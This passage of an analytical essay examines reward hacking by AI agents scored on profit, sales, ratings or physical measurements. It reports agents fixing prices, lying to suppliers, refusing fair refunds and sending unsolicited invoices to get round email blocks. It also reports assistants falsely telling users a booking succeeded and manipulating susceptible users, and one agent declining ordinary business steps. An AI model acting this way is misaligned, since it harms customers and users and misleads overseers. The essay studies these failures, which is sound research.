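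This proof assumes that managers care only about expected money, and that the skilled one earns the excess return with certainty. An unskilled manager who dislikes risk might be deterred sooner. But the published version, Foster and Young's *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), also concludes that no pay scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Foster and Young argue that postponing bonuses or clawing them back doesn't solve the problem unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies. Makarov and Plantin are more hopeful about postponing pay in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, which proposes long-term contracts whose payment dates depend on results so far.

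Unlike a fund manager, an AI policy can't turn the job down, so a developer can make the penalty for a crash as large as it likes without losing the skilled candidates. A training reward is also more like a score than a salary. The result about pay therefore doesn't rule out a good reward for training.

### A score that resists these tricks

Goetzmann, Spiegel, Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, looked for a score that a manager couldn't raise without real information. The Sharpe ratio fails this test. A fund can sell one option and keep its money in safe assets. If the option expires worthless, the fund has a steady gain with no measured variation, so its Sharpe ratio is infinite. A manager can also protect a lucky start by moving into cash for the rest of the year.

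Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, lists four requirements for a manipulation-proof measure. It has to give each fund a single number. The number can't depend on the fund's size. A manager without special information shouldn't expect to gain by departing from the benchmark, while an informed one should be able to. And the measure has to be consistent with the standard theory of how markets set prices. The formula that meets them is

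Θ = 1 / ((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln(average of [(1 + r) / (1 + f)]^(1 − ρ)).

Here r is the fund's return in each period, f is the return on a safe asset, and Δt is the length of a period in years. The number ρ sets how strongly the score penalises losses and is usually between 2 and 4. The result Θ is the safe yearly return, above f, that would be worth as much as the fund's risky returns.

Suppose a fund beats the safe asset by 1 percent in 99 months and loses half its value in the hundredth. Its average excess return is still about 6 percent a year, but with ρ = 3, Θ is about −6 percent. A total loss would take Θ to minus infinity, a penalty no fee contract could match.

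The guarantee holds only if the benchmark is the best choice for someone with no special information and ρ fits that benchmark. If ρ is too low, a manager could raise the expected score just by borrowing more. The formula also takes returns as given, so a spoofer's profits would score very well. Outside finance, it may be hard to say what the benchmark is, since a shop, for example, has no market portfolio to use as one.

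The bigger problem for training is that the guarantee applies to the expected score, but a score computed from an actual record can only penalise losses in that record. If the hundred months above had ended one month early, Θ would have been about +12 percent.

### What a learner does with a loss it hasn't seen

None of this work on fund managers and performance scores is about training AI, so applying it to a learning system is an inference. For example, suppose a policy has a 1 percent chance of a large loss in each episode (one complete trial). If the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no such loss in 100 of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The developer would need about 300 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

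In the 37 percent of batches without a loss, the risky policy can earn more than a safer one, and training then reinforces the risk-taking. The same would happen with the office controller that bought electricity at wholesale prices.

Over enough episodes, the losses do appear, and a learner that counts them at full size will learn to avoid the risky policy. That may take an afternoon in a simulator, but with real money the developer pays for every loss, and the first one may bankrupt the company.

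Running a thousand copies of a trading policy through the same calm month gives only one month of evidence about crash risk, because a crash can hit all of them at once. Lo describes funds whose returns look unrelated in normal times but fall together in a crisis. In his model, where a crisis has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in each period, two funds can have a correlation of about 0.01 overall but about 0.9 during a crisis.

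If the copies follow different strategies, choosing the most profitable favours the lucky ones, as it does in a backtest. Lo calculates that the best of 30 funds with no skill should have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.04, slightly higher than that of Capital Decimation Partners.

Some direct evidence about learners comes from deep hedging, in which a neural network learns to make trades that offset the risk of having sold an option. *Is the difference between deep hedging and delta hedging a statistical arbitrage?* (2024) compares these networks with a textbook hedge in simulated markets. When the training objective penalised losses too lightly relative to gains, the network learned the ordinary hedge plus a speculative bet that exploited the light penalty. The bet disappeared when the objective was the average loss in a small enough share of the worst outcomes. *Deep Hedging with Options Using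 the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) found no such bets in its own hedging system.

A stricter objective can remove hidden risk-taking if the training data include enough bad outcomes. A simulator can generate as many as necessary, but a live market may not, because the worst 5 percent of days in a calm year are still fairly calm.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the profit

A developer could also reward good reasons for a trade if returns are too noisy to trust. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to pick Chinese stocks from daily news. The reward was the chosen stocks' return over the next ten days, minus the market's return and trading costs. They argue that profit often comes from luck, so a model trained on this reward alone memorises recent winners and makes up justifications for buying them.

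The system retrieves the news passages that mention the chosen stocks. A second language model then judges whether the passages support the reasoning, whether the reasoning leads to the decision, and whether the passages support the decision. The average of these three judgements is a score s between 0 and 1.

Sun and colleagues tried multiplying a trade's return, r, by a score for the model's reasoning, s. This backfired because a poor explanation made a loss smaller, and the trained model's reasoning scores accordingly fell from 0.711 on profitable trades to 0.578 on losing ones. They also tried adding 2s to the return. Their preferred reward is r × (0.5 + s) after a gain and r × (2 − s) after a loss. A 4 percent gain then counts as 6 with perfect reasoning and 2 with the worst, while a 4 percent loss counts as −4 with perfect reasoning and −8 with the worst.

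They trained the models on data from July 2024 to June 2025 and tested them on the following four months. They also tested the models on US stocks without further training.

| Model | Return, China | Largest fall, China | Reasoning score, China | Return, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.9% | 4.2% | – | 10.4% |
| Untrained model | 32.6% | 9.8% | 0.897 | 16.9% |
| Trained on return only | 37.6% | 10.9% | 0.437 | 12.6% |
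| Return plus 2s | 39.4% | 12.0% | 0.956 | 11.4% |
| Preferred reward | 37.8% | 12.0% | 0.974 | 15.3% |

The most convincing result is that the reasoning score collapsed when the model was trained on returns alone. The rate of invented facts also rose, from 2 to 23 percent. Profit went up at the same time, so anyone watching only profit would have thought the model was improving.

The evidence that checking the reasoning produces better traders is weak. In China, the preferred reward earned almost exactly what return-only training did. In the US, the untrained model earned more than all three trained ones, though results varied so much between runs that its lead over the preferred reward means little. In both countries, every trained model also had a larger fall than the untrained one. The high reasoning scores are partly circular, because training rewarded the model for them. The judge is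 also a language model, the kind of grader that grounded rewards were supposed to replace. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might teach the model to fool the judge.

Their training algorithm could also remove the size of a crash from the training signal. It samples eight answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers take the same hidden risk and the other four don't. On a calm day, the risky answers get +1 and the safe ones get −1. On a crash day, the signs switch, but the scores are the same size whether the crash loses 10 percent or everything. If 99 days in 100 are calm, training reinforces the risky answers on those 99 days, even though the data includes the crash.

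Sun and colleagues did not test for hidden risk, and four months in which both markets rose would not have revealed it. The reasoning check might not detect it either, because the argument "A crash this month is unlikely, so selling insurance against one will probably make money" is true and follows from the evidence.

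## What have language models done when scored on profit, sales or attention?

Language models are trained on text about cartels, bluffing and crash insurance, so an instruction to make money may be enough for them to try such things. In most published experiments, researchers tell an ordinary model to earn as much as it can, in a simulation or a real business, without changing its weights. In a handful of other studies, researchers trained models on how an audience responded, though the audience was usually made up of other language models.

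### A simulated vending machine

The best-known simulation is *Vending-Bench 2* from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses. It gives a model $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year. The model searches for wholesalers, orders stock by email, fills the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to overcharge, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends if the model can't pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

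The model is told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year, so a refund only lowers its score. In a version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each is scored on its own balance.

This table gives average final balances over five or six single-player runs. The conduct in the last column comes from both versions.

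| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Fixed prices with rivals, avoided refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined cartels and broke them, invented supplier bids, ignored refunds |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
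| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion, lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

Claude Opus 4.6 brought the benchmark to wide attention in early 2026. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that the model avoided refunds and coordinated prices. Tangermann, in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, reported that it formed a cartel and quoted it as saying, "My pricing coordination worked!" The model also sold stock at a markup to rivals that had run short.

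The pricing agents in economists' experiments mostly had to infer each other's intentions from prices. Models in the Arena can write to each other, so they make explicit agreements and then break them. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each knew that its rivals were AI models but not which ones, because all of them used human names. All three paid $1.50 for a bottled drink. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, waited for the others to agree, and then cut its own price to $2.14.

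Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Three sellers splitting the customers equally at $2.15 would each earn about 22 cents per customer in the market, while one that took them all at $2.14 would earn 64 cents. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it wouldn't report the matter to head office. When Opus then matched the $2.14 price, Sol asked management to fine or disqualify it. Management answered every message by saying it had received the report and might or might not act.

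Vending Times (2026) counts 11 broken agreements by Opus, two by Sol and one by Kimi. That count is a poor measure of harm, because a model that breaks a price-fixing deal with its rivals saves its customers money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes invented supplier bids and ignored refunds, which have no such benefit.

### From cartels to invented price lists

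Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three new models colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games.

In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the reduced prices "for months". It had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused its request for a price of $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

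Grok 4.7 told one supplier that a rival wholesaler's price was $2.45 when it was $2.55. It also wrote a standing policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments sent by mistake. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that no one had charged it for and continued selling stock it had promised to withdraw.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see when it wrote, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. GPT-6 Astra never lied by that standard. Andon Labs found that the prices GPT-5.5 cited were accurate, which is good evidence about how it negotiated but weaker evidence about how it treated everyone else.

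Astra had the highest balance and never lied, but it may have earned more just because it is better at running a vending machine. A training algorithm would compare several attempts by one model, rather than comparing Astra with Opus. In Opus 5.5's attempt, the false quote cut the price of a soda by 26 percent. If a developer trained Opus on its bank balance, that run would score higher than an otherwise identical one in which it told the truth.

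Opus 5.5 earned about $1,950 less than Opus 5 in the single-player version, where there is nobody to collude with, so its lower score doesn't measure how much money it lost by giving up collusion.

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs on a larger study of 20 commercial models, and the results are consistent with Andon's own reports. Soltes told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the agents' misconduct was deliberate and meant "to maximize profitability". That seems a fair description of the models' written reasoning, at least where a model computes a false price list line by line.

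### Did the models think it was a game?

A model that believes it is playing a business game may see lying to a supplier as no more harmful than bluffing in poker. The set-up gives the model reason to think it is in a game, because the prompt announces a final score, a year passes in a few thousand messages, and head office gives everyone the same evasive answer. Andon Labs noticed signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was in a simulation when the company first tested it. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, has said it is unclear whether the models know this, according to Vending Times.

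This weakens any prediction about how these models would treat real suppliers, and TechRepublic rightly warns that the result doesn't prove how Opus 5 would behave in a live business. But knowing it's a game doesn't fully explain the lying. GPT-6 Astra had the same prompt and the same evasive management and didn't lie, so if Astra knew it was a game, that knowledge doesn't force a model to cheat. The objection also matters less for training than for deployment. If a simulated bank balance is the reward, training reinforces lies that raise it, whether or not the model believed it was dealing with real people.

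### Other simulated businesses

A profit goal can also have subtler effects than a cartel. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) gave eight models from different providers business scenarios containing an ambiguous safety warning, in some trials adding an ordinary instruction to maximise profitability. Across 3,600 trials, the instruction made judgements of the warnings 6.8 percentage points more permissive, and models escalated the problem to the board 13.9 points less often. The instruction that produced the 6.8-point shift even warned against both needless escalation and failing to report material risks. An equally forceful instruction to put safety first produced no comparable shift.

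In these scenarios, the models treated the same evidence as less serious but did not invent anything. This would be hard to detect from any single decision. The mistake might not show up in profits for years either, as with the funds that sold crash insurance.

*CoffeeBench* (2026) puts six agents in an economy of two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers, each trying to maximise its own net income over 90 simulated days. GPT-6 Astra, which had been honest as a vending operator, proposed that two firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could book revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted.

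This is an old accounting trick. Suppose a roaster pays $10 for a sack of beans, sells it to a retailer for $100, then buys it back for $100. Neither firm has gained any cash from the exchange, and no coffee has reached a consumer. But the roaster's accounts now show $100 of revenue, a $90 profit, and a sack of beans valued at $100. A reward based on accounts like these would include the false profit, but one based on cash would not, which supports Vending-Bench's rule that unrealised profits don't count.

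Astra behaved differently in the two simulations, which also makes it hard to call a model honest or dishonest in general. Unlike the vending business, *CoffeeBench* offered an obvious way to inflate revenue with a partner.

*Claude Coke*, a position paper from ETH Zurich (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026), describes three experiments on what happens when an agent's business is failing. In the first, an economy of small agent-run businesses, ordinary coordination failures between agents often led to bankruptcy. In the second, an agent under financial pressure could choose which tools to use to recover its losses, and it often chose harmful ones, such as dark-web activities. The third tested how readily browser agents would complete a purchase at a simulated checkout when the web page hid that the deal was illicit. The researchers repeated the work in December 2026 with 16 newer models,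 two of which had had their ability to refuse requests removed.

The researchers chose which tools a failing agent could reach, so the paper is better evidence of what such an agent will accept than of what it would seek out. It is useful because it links an agent's losses to its conduct. Most policies lose money early in live training, which is when they would face the pressure that *Claude Coke* describes.

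### Real shops and their customers

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), customers exploited the model more successfully than it exploited them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment that Andon Labs helped to run. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reports that the model, nicknamed Claudius, sold items at a loss and let employees talk it into discounts. It also turned down $100 for drinks that cost $15. According to the technology site The Decoder, employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes for a small fraction of what they had cost.

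Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* went further when a similar shop opened in their newsroom. The agent there started with $1,000 and had a second agent as its chief executive. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the staff talked the first agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and its entire stock.

The model lost money, so this isn't reward hacking. But it does show that some real customers study a shopkeeper's weaknesses for fun, which simulated customers rarely do. A profit reward would have recorded each of these losses accurately, and training on it should make a model harder to fool, though how is less certain. Refusing every refund request is an easy way to stop giving money away, and some of the vending models already refused refunds to customers with a fair complaint.

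In its second phase, the office shop became profitable, and weeks with negative margins largely disappeared. The operators had switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and opened locations in New York and London. Anthropic thinks the first version probably struggled because it lacked suitable tools, so it gave Claudius, the agent running the shop, better web access and added other agents, including a chief executive. The Decoder reports that the shop could still be manipulated and made legal errors. The improvement came from newer models, better tools and more bureaucracy, not from training Claudius on the shop's revenue.

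Andon Labs gave an agent based on Google's Gemini $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm, where human baristas made the coffee. By 12 May 2026, about a month after opening, the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, some of that on set-up costs. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports ordinary mistakes, such as ordering canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves. A member of Andon's staff blamed the agent's limited context window, since the agent lost track of earlier orders once they dropped out of it.

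### Invoices for strangers

Models running other real businesses came much closer to fraud. Bottleneck Labs, a startup, first gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working iPhone app, a computer and $350 for 24 hours. The startup's *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the app gained five users but no new revenue, and the cash fell to $250.50. The company then repeated the experiment with seven models, giving each $300, its own computer and 72 hours. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

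Qwen 3.8 set up a service to audit public software projects and sent free reports to the projects' owners until its email providers blocked it. It got around the block by using the payment company Stripe, which emails customers on a seller's behalf, to send 50 invoices totaling $12,350 to people who had ordered nothing. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was a legitimate sales technique. Grok 4.5 got around its email limit in the same way and billed strangers $81. It had earlier emailed hundreds of job seekers, whose addresses it collected from an online forum, with offers to rewrite their CVs. One recipient reported getting about three of these emails a day.

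Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) says the company stopped the agents and voided the invoices once complaints came in. The seven agents together earned nothing. Strangers did not pay, email providers cut off the spam, and one victim complained in public, but the agents' score would have reflected only the lack of payment. The invoices averaged $247 and cost almost nothing to send. If one recipient in fifty had paid by mistake, those payments would have been the experiment's only revenue, and a reward based on the bank balance would have counted them as sales.

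Grok also paid itself $5, which Bottleneck Labs left out of the revenue figure. A program that read revenue from the payment account might have counted the payment, whatever Grok's purpose was.

These agents had real money and their invoices went to real people, which makes it harder to dismiss their behaviour as play. Some of the agents may still have suspected a test, since few owners hand over a computer and $300 with a one-line instruction.

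### The winner that sold nothing

On 5 December 2026, Andon Labs published a more careful test, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), in which three models invented their own businesses and competed for real profit. Each ran five businesses, with $1,000 of starting capital apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the set-up. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and a way to take payments. The rules banned cold outreach and selling anything a customer could get from a chatbot, and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. The businesses launched on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

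| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 altogether, so an untouched account would have done better than any of them. Astra, the model that came first, had no customers and spent only $65 per business on advertising. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, asked for human help 21 times, and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away people who wanted to pay. Claude's funeral-programme business had the highest revenue, $338 from two sales, and also the largest loss, $503.

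It is unclear whether Astra was gaming the score. Declining to spend on a business that is likely to lose money is sensible, and a profit score should favour it. But 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that, according to Andon, Astra based its case for doing nothing more on pessimism than on data. Astra made so few attempts to sell that it learned little about whether customers existed.

The short contest made inaction look better than it was. A hypothetical business that costs $100 to set up and then earns $10 a day would be down $70 after three days, worse than doing nothing, but up $200 after thirty. A reward calculated on the third day would teach a policy not to start the business. Sales were also rare, with 12 in a combined 1,155 hours of trading, or about one every four days per business. Until some attempt makes a profit, a learning algorithm that compares these attempts can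 only reinforce the ones that lost the least money.

The real-world test was a good check on competence, though. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into about 31 times as much in the vending simulation, but its successor found no customers in 77 hours. The tasks differed, and inventing a business in three days is harder than stocking a machine for a year. Still, nobody could have learned from the simulation's leaderboard that these models weren't ready. All 12 sales came through Google ads, and Claude turned 1.7 percent of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people.

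Scoring models on real-world results did not prevent dishonesty. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have, while Claude refused to enter a false date. Neon finished last, but not because anyone penalised it for the birth dates. The reports did not describe spam like that of the Bottleneck agents, possibly in part because cold outreach was banned. The models were also different, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the ban reduced spam.

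The scores also left out the cost of running the models. Andon Labs did not publish that figure for MMM-Bench. In Bottleneck's experiment, the agents used around $2,800 of computing and spent only $360 on everything else. A developer who wants an agent to cover its own costs would have to deduct the computing bill from the reward, which would strengthen the incentive to do little.

### Training on simulated audiences

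Batu El and James Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) tested whether training a language model for market success can accidentally make it misaligned. Unlike the businesses described so far, the study changed the models' weights. El and Zou trained two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, one Qwen and one Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

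For each task, GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personal backgrounds. Each simulated person wrote their thoughts on several versions of the text and picked the one they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning versions, and the other also taught it to predict what the audience would think.

In the main results, misconduct rose by more than success did. Sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 percent. In the elections, vote share rose by 4.9 percent, disinformation by 22.3 percent and populist rhetoric by 12.5 percent. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 percent and disinformation by 188.6 percent. Misconduct rose despite instructions to the models to stay faithful to the facts they had received.

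These are relative increases, so a 14 percent rise in deceptive pitches doesn't mean that another 14 pitches in every 100 became deceptive. The more important limit is that the simulated buyers chose after reading a pitch and never received the product. A real buyer who finds that the pan isn't made of what the seller promised can return it and leave a bad review, and either would lower a reward based on later sales. Voters and social media readers have fewer ways to discover that they were deceived, so the results for politics and news more plausibly apply outside the simulation. Language models also judged which texts were deceptive, though people checked a sample of those judgements.

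In *Moloch's Bargain*, the trained models misled the people judging them. A model can also raise its score without deceiving anyone, by finding a gap in the rules. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studied this using 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, the researchers took a real regulation whose loophole the authorities had later closed, and removed the fix. One was the American rule that lets company insiders trade shares under a plan made in advance. Insiders could adopt a plan and trade almost immediately until regulators imposed a waiting period.

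The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, to write strategies for someone living under the rules. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each strategy into a set of permitted actions, worked out their effects from a fixed written description, and scored the outcome. The reward had two parts:

R = η + q.

Here η is 1 if the strategy beat the best score so far and 0.5 if it was valid but no better, and q, between 0 and 1, depends on the strategy's rank within its round. A strategy that broke a rule earned nothing. Whenever the model found a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it and continued.

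On the historical cases, the trained model rediscovered 61.25 percent of the loopholes that authorities had closed. One invented environment, from the paper's opening example, concerned engagement on social media. In it, the trained model scored about 25 times the 720 that the same model reached through repeated prompting without training. No users took part, so the score measures how well a plan exploited the written rules of a simulated platform, not how much attention real people would have given.

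Two details make the result less alarming. Sampling many strategies from the model before training recovered 53.75 percent of the historical loopholes, so training added 7.5 percentage points. The model had quite possibly read about some of them, since the researchers collected their cases from news reports, forums and policy documents. And although nobody told the model to look for loopholes, it was given a growing list of banned tricks and rewarded for beating the previous best, which together are close to an instruction to find another loophole.

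Liu and colleagues addressed the concern that the model was gaming the simulator rather than the rules. Human annotators accepted 89.8 percent of a sample of the simulator's interpretations of the strategies, and the trained model couldn't reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher. Penalties and other changes to the training only slowed the search for loopholes. Built-in refusals rarely helped either, because openly harmful requests trigger them and a request to improve an outcome looks harmless.

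### Training on what users like

The thumbs-up button is the closest thing today's chatbots have to consequential feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied what a model could learn from such feedback. They trained Llama 3 8B with reinforcement learning in four settings, including a travel-booking assistant and a chatbot that gives emotional support. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings.

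The booking assistant learned to say that a booking had succeeded when the system had returned an error. The simulated user rated the conversation before finding out, so the assistant got a good rating for the lie. In the support setting, the model learned to encourage some users' harmful habits, including drug use, because those users rewarded it for agreeing with them.

The researchers then made only 2 percent of the simulated users susceptible to this manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from what it knew about them and manipulated them. It behaved properly with the other 98 percent, whom it could not have manipulated without lowering its ratings. This behaviour is hard to catch by reading samples, because a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly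 failed to flag the trained models. Adding safety examples to the training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had around 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people and endorsed plainly bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

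This is the only one of these training cases with a real audience, and it is also the least controlled. OpenAI had changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. Its account still fits what Williams and colleagues found. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the results of its standard evaluations and of trials with a small group of users looked good. The trial users liked the new version, so their approval could not have revealed the problem.

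Silver and Sutton's cake example helps to explain why this feedback failed, even though it came from real people who had read the answers. A rating is good evidence of whether the user enjoyed the reply. But a user who rates praise for a business plan is only prejudging the plan, because they rate the reply within minutes and the business may take a year to fail.

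## Can a physical measurement be gamed?

Flattery can't change a testing machine's readings, which is one reason to take seriously Cubuk's claim that Periodic Labs' rewards are hard to hack. But the machine is only one part of the measurement process, and the training algorithm receives only the final number.

### From a metal bar to a number

Suppose a laboratory rewards a policy for the strength of the alloys it designs. A robot cuts a bar, a machine pulls it until it breaks, a sensor records the force, and a program divides the largest force by the bar's cross-sectional area. A bar of 100 square millimetres breaks at 50,000 newtons, so its strength is 500 megapascals (MPa). In this invented example, each link could report a higher strength for the same alloy:

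| Link | What goes wrong | Reported strength |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | The bar's area is 10 percent larger than the program assumes | 550 MPa |
| Instrument | The force sensor reads 5 percent high once it has warmed up | 525 MPa |
| Analysis software | The program counts an electrical spike of 3,000 newtons as part of the load | 530 MPa |
| Final number | The database keeps the best of five bars instead of their average | perhaps 520 MPa |

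A policy can benefit from a sensor's errors without understanding sensors. If it chooses the order of the tests and happens to put some recipes late in the day, when the sensor is warm, those recipes score higher. Training then reinforces both the recipes and the timing.

Faults like these are common. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) lists instrument drift, ageing reagents and changes in the surroundings among the things that quickly make a laboratory's learned policies unreliable. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the conditions a system orders, those that occur and those the instruments record. It points out that a badly chosen experiment and a badly executed one both lower a single reward, so researchers can't tell from the reward which to fix. For the same reason, they can't tell whether a higher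 score came from a better alloy or a thicker bar.

### The circuit that became a radio

The best-known case of an optimiser exploiting real hardware comes from *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002), which describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal. The target frequency was 25,000 cycles per second (25 kHz). Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, but this circuit had only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them.

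A genetic algorithm proposed switch settings, a computer applied them to the real board, and an instrument measured the output. The score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the signal's strength and f is its average frequency over 20 readings taken within 2 milliseconds. The lowest and highest of those readings are f_min and f_max, and a wider gap between them lowers the score. The constant k is set so that a perfectly steady 25 kHz signal adds 3 points. Below 60 Hz, only the signal's strength counted.

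Layzell rewarded the strength of any signal, even noise, because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate and the algorithm needed something to start from. The lower limit of 60 cycles per second was meant to exclude hum from the British mains supply, which runs at 50. The experimenters had already thought of electrical interference and blocked one source of it.

Half of the 20 runs produced genuine oscillators. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and their frequencies fluctuated rapidly. These circuits picked up and amplified radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The copper tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the radio signal was steady enough over the short sampling period to earn a good score.

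This could happen because the circuits were real. A simulation includes only the influences its programmer has thought of, and a programmer simulating ten transistors would not include the computer on the next desk. On a real board, anything that affects the voltage can affect the score. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such incidents, that this kind of cheating was only possible in a physical medium. A system trained in the real world can therefore exploit influences that a simulator would leave out.

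Other circuits from the same line of work depended on the equipment around them. Some used the oscilloscope as part of the circuit and stopped working when somebody unplugged it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

A more accurate instrument would not have revealed that the circuit was acting as a radio, because the signal was real. The mistake was to infer that the circuit had generated it. A longer measurement would probably have shown that the frequency fluctuated, and moving the board to a room without computers would have removed the signal. It's fair to object that the score explicitly rewarded noise, but Layzell had a good reason for that, and developers face the same choice whenever a reward for the final goal alone is too rare to learn from.

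### Robots that open the wrong drawer

Recent work on robots has found a similar problem with cameras. In an older case, people judged a robot hand from a single camera angle, and the hand only seemed to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues to depth. Developers now often use a model instead of people to score images of the robot at work.

*CriticHack* (2026) used such scores to train a policy to open a particular drawer. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer more often, by 10.9 points, so other failures must have fallen by about 21 points. When the same policy trained on the simulator's record of whether it had completed the task, only the success rate rose. The same problem occurred with a second scoring model and also on a physical robot.

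This happens because training favours whatever scores better than the attempts it replaces. An attempt that opens the wrong drawer can score higher than one that opens nothing, so training can turn some failures into successes and others into more convincing failures. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement and missed the more convincing failures.

This is good evidence that a policy can learn to exploit a camera-based reward on real hardware. It is weaker evidence that a policy could exploit a force sensor, because a model that judges pictures is more like a human rater than a testing machine.

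### The A-Lab dispute

Analysis software can also report a false success when nothing is trying to exploit it. The A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders, much as Periodic Labs does. Cubuk co-wrote the paper that introduced it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023). According to Chemistry World (2024), the paper originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days.

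For each target, robots made a sample and measured its X-ray diffraction pattern. Two machine-learning models then estimated which compounds the sample contained and in what proportions. The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so the models relied on patterns simulated from predicted crystal structures. Another program checked the result by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts the details of an assumed structure until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. The A-Lab counted the attempt as a success if the target made up more than half of the sample, and otherwise tried another recipe.

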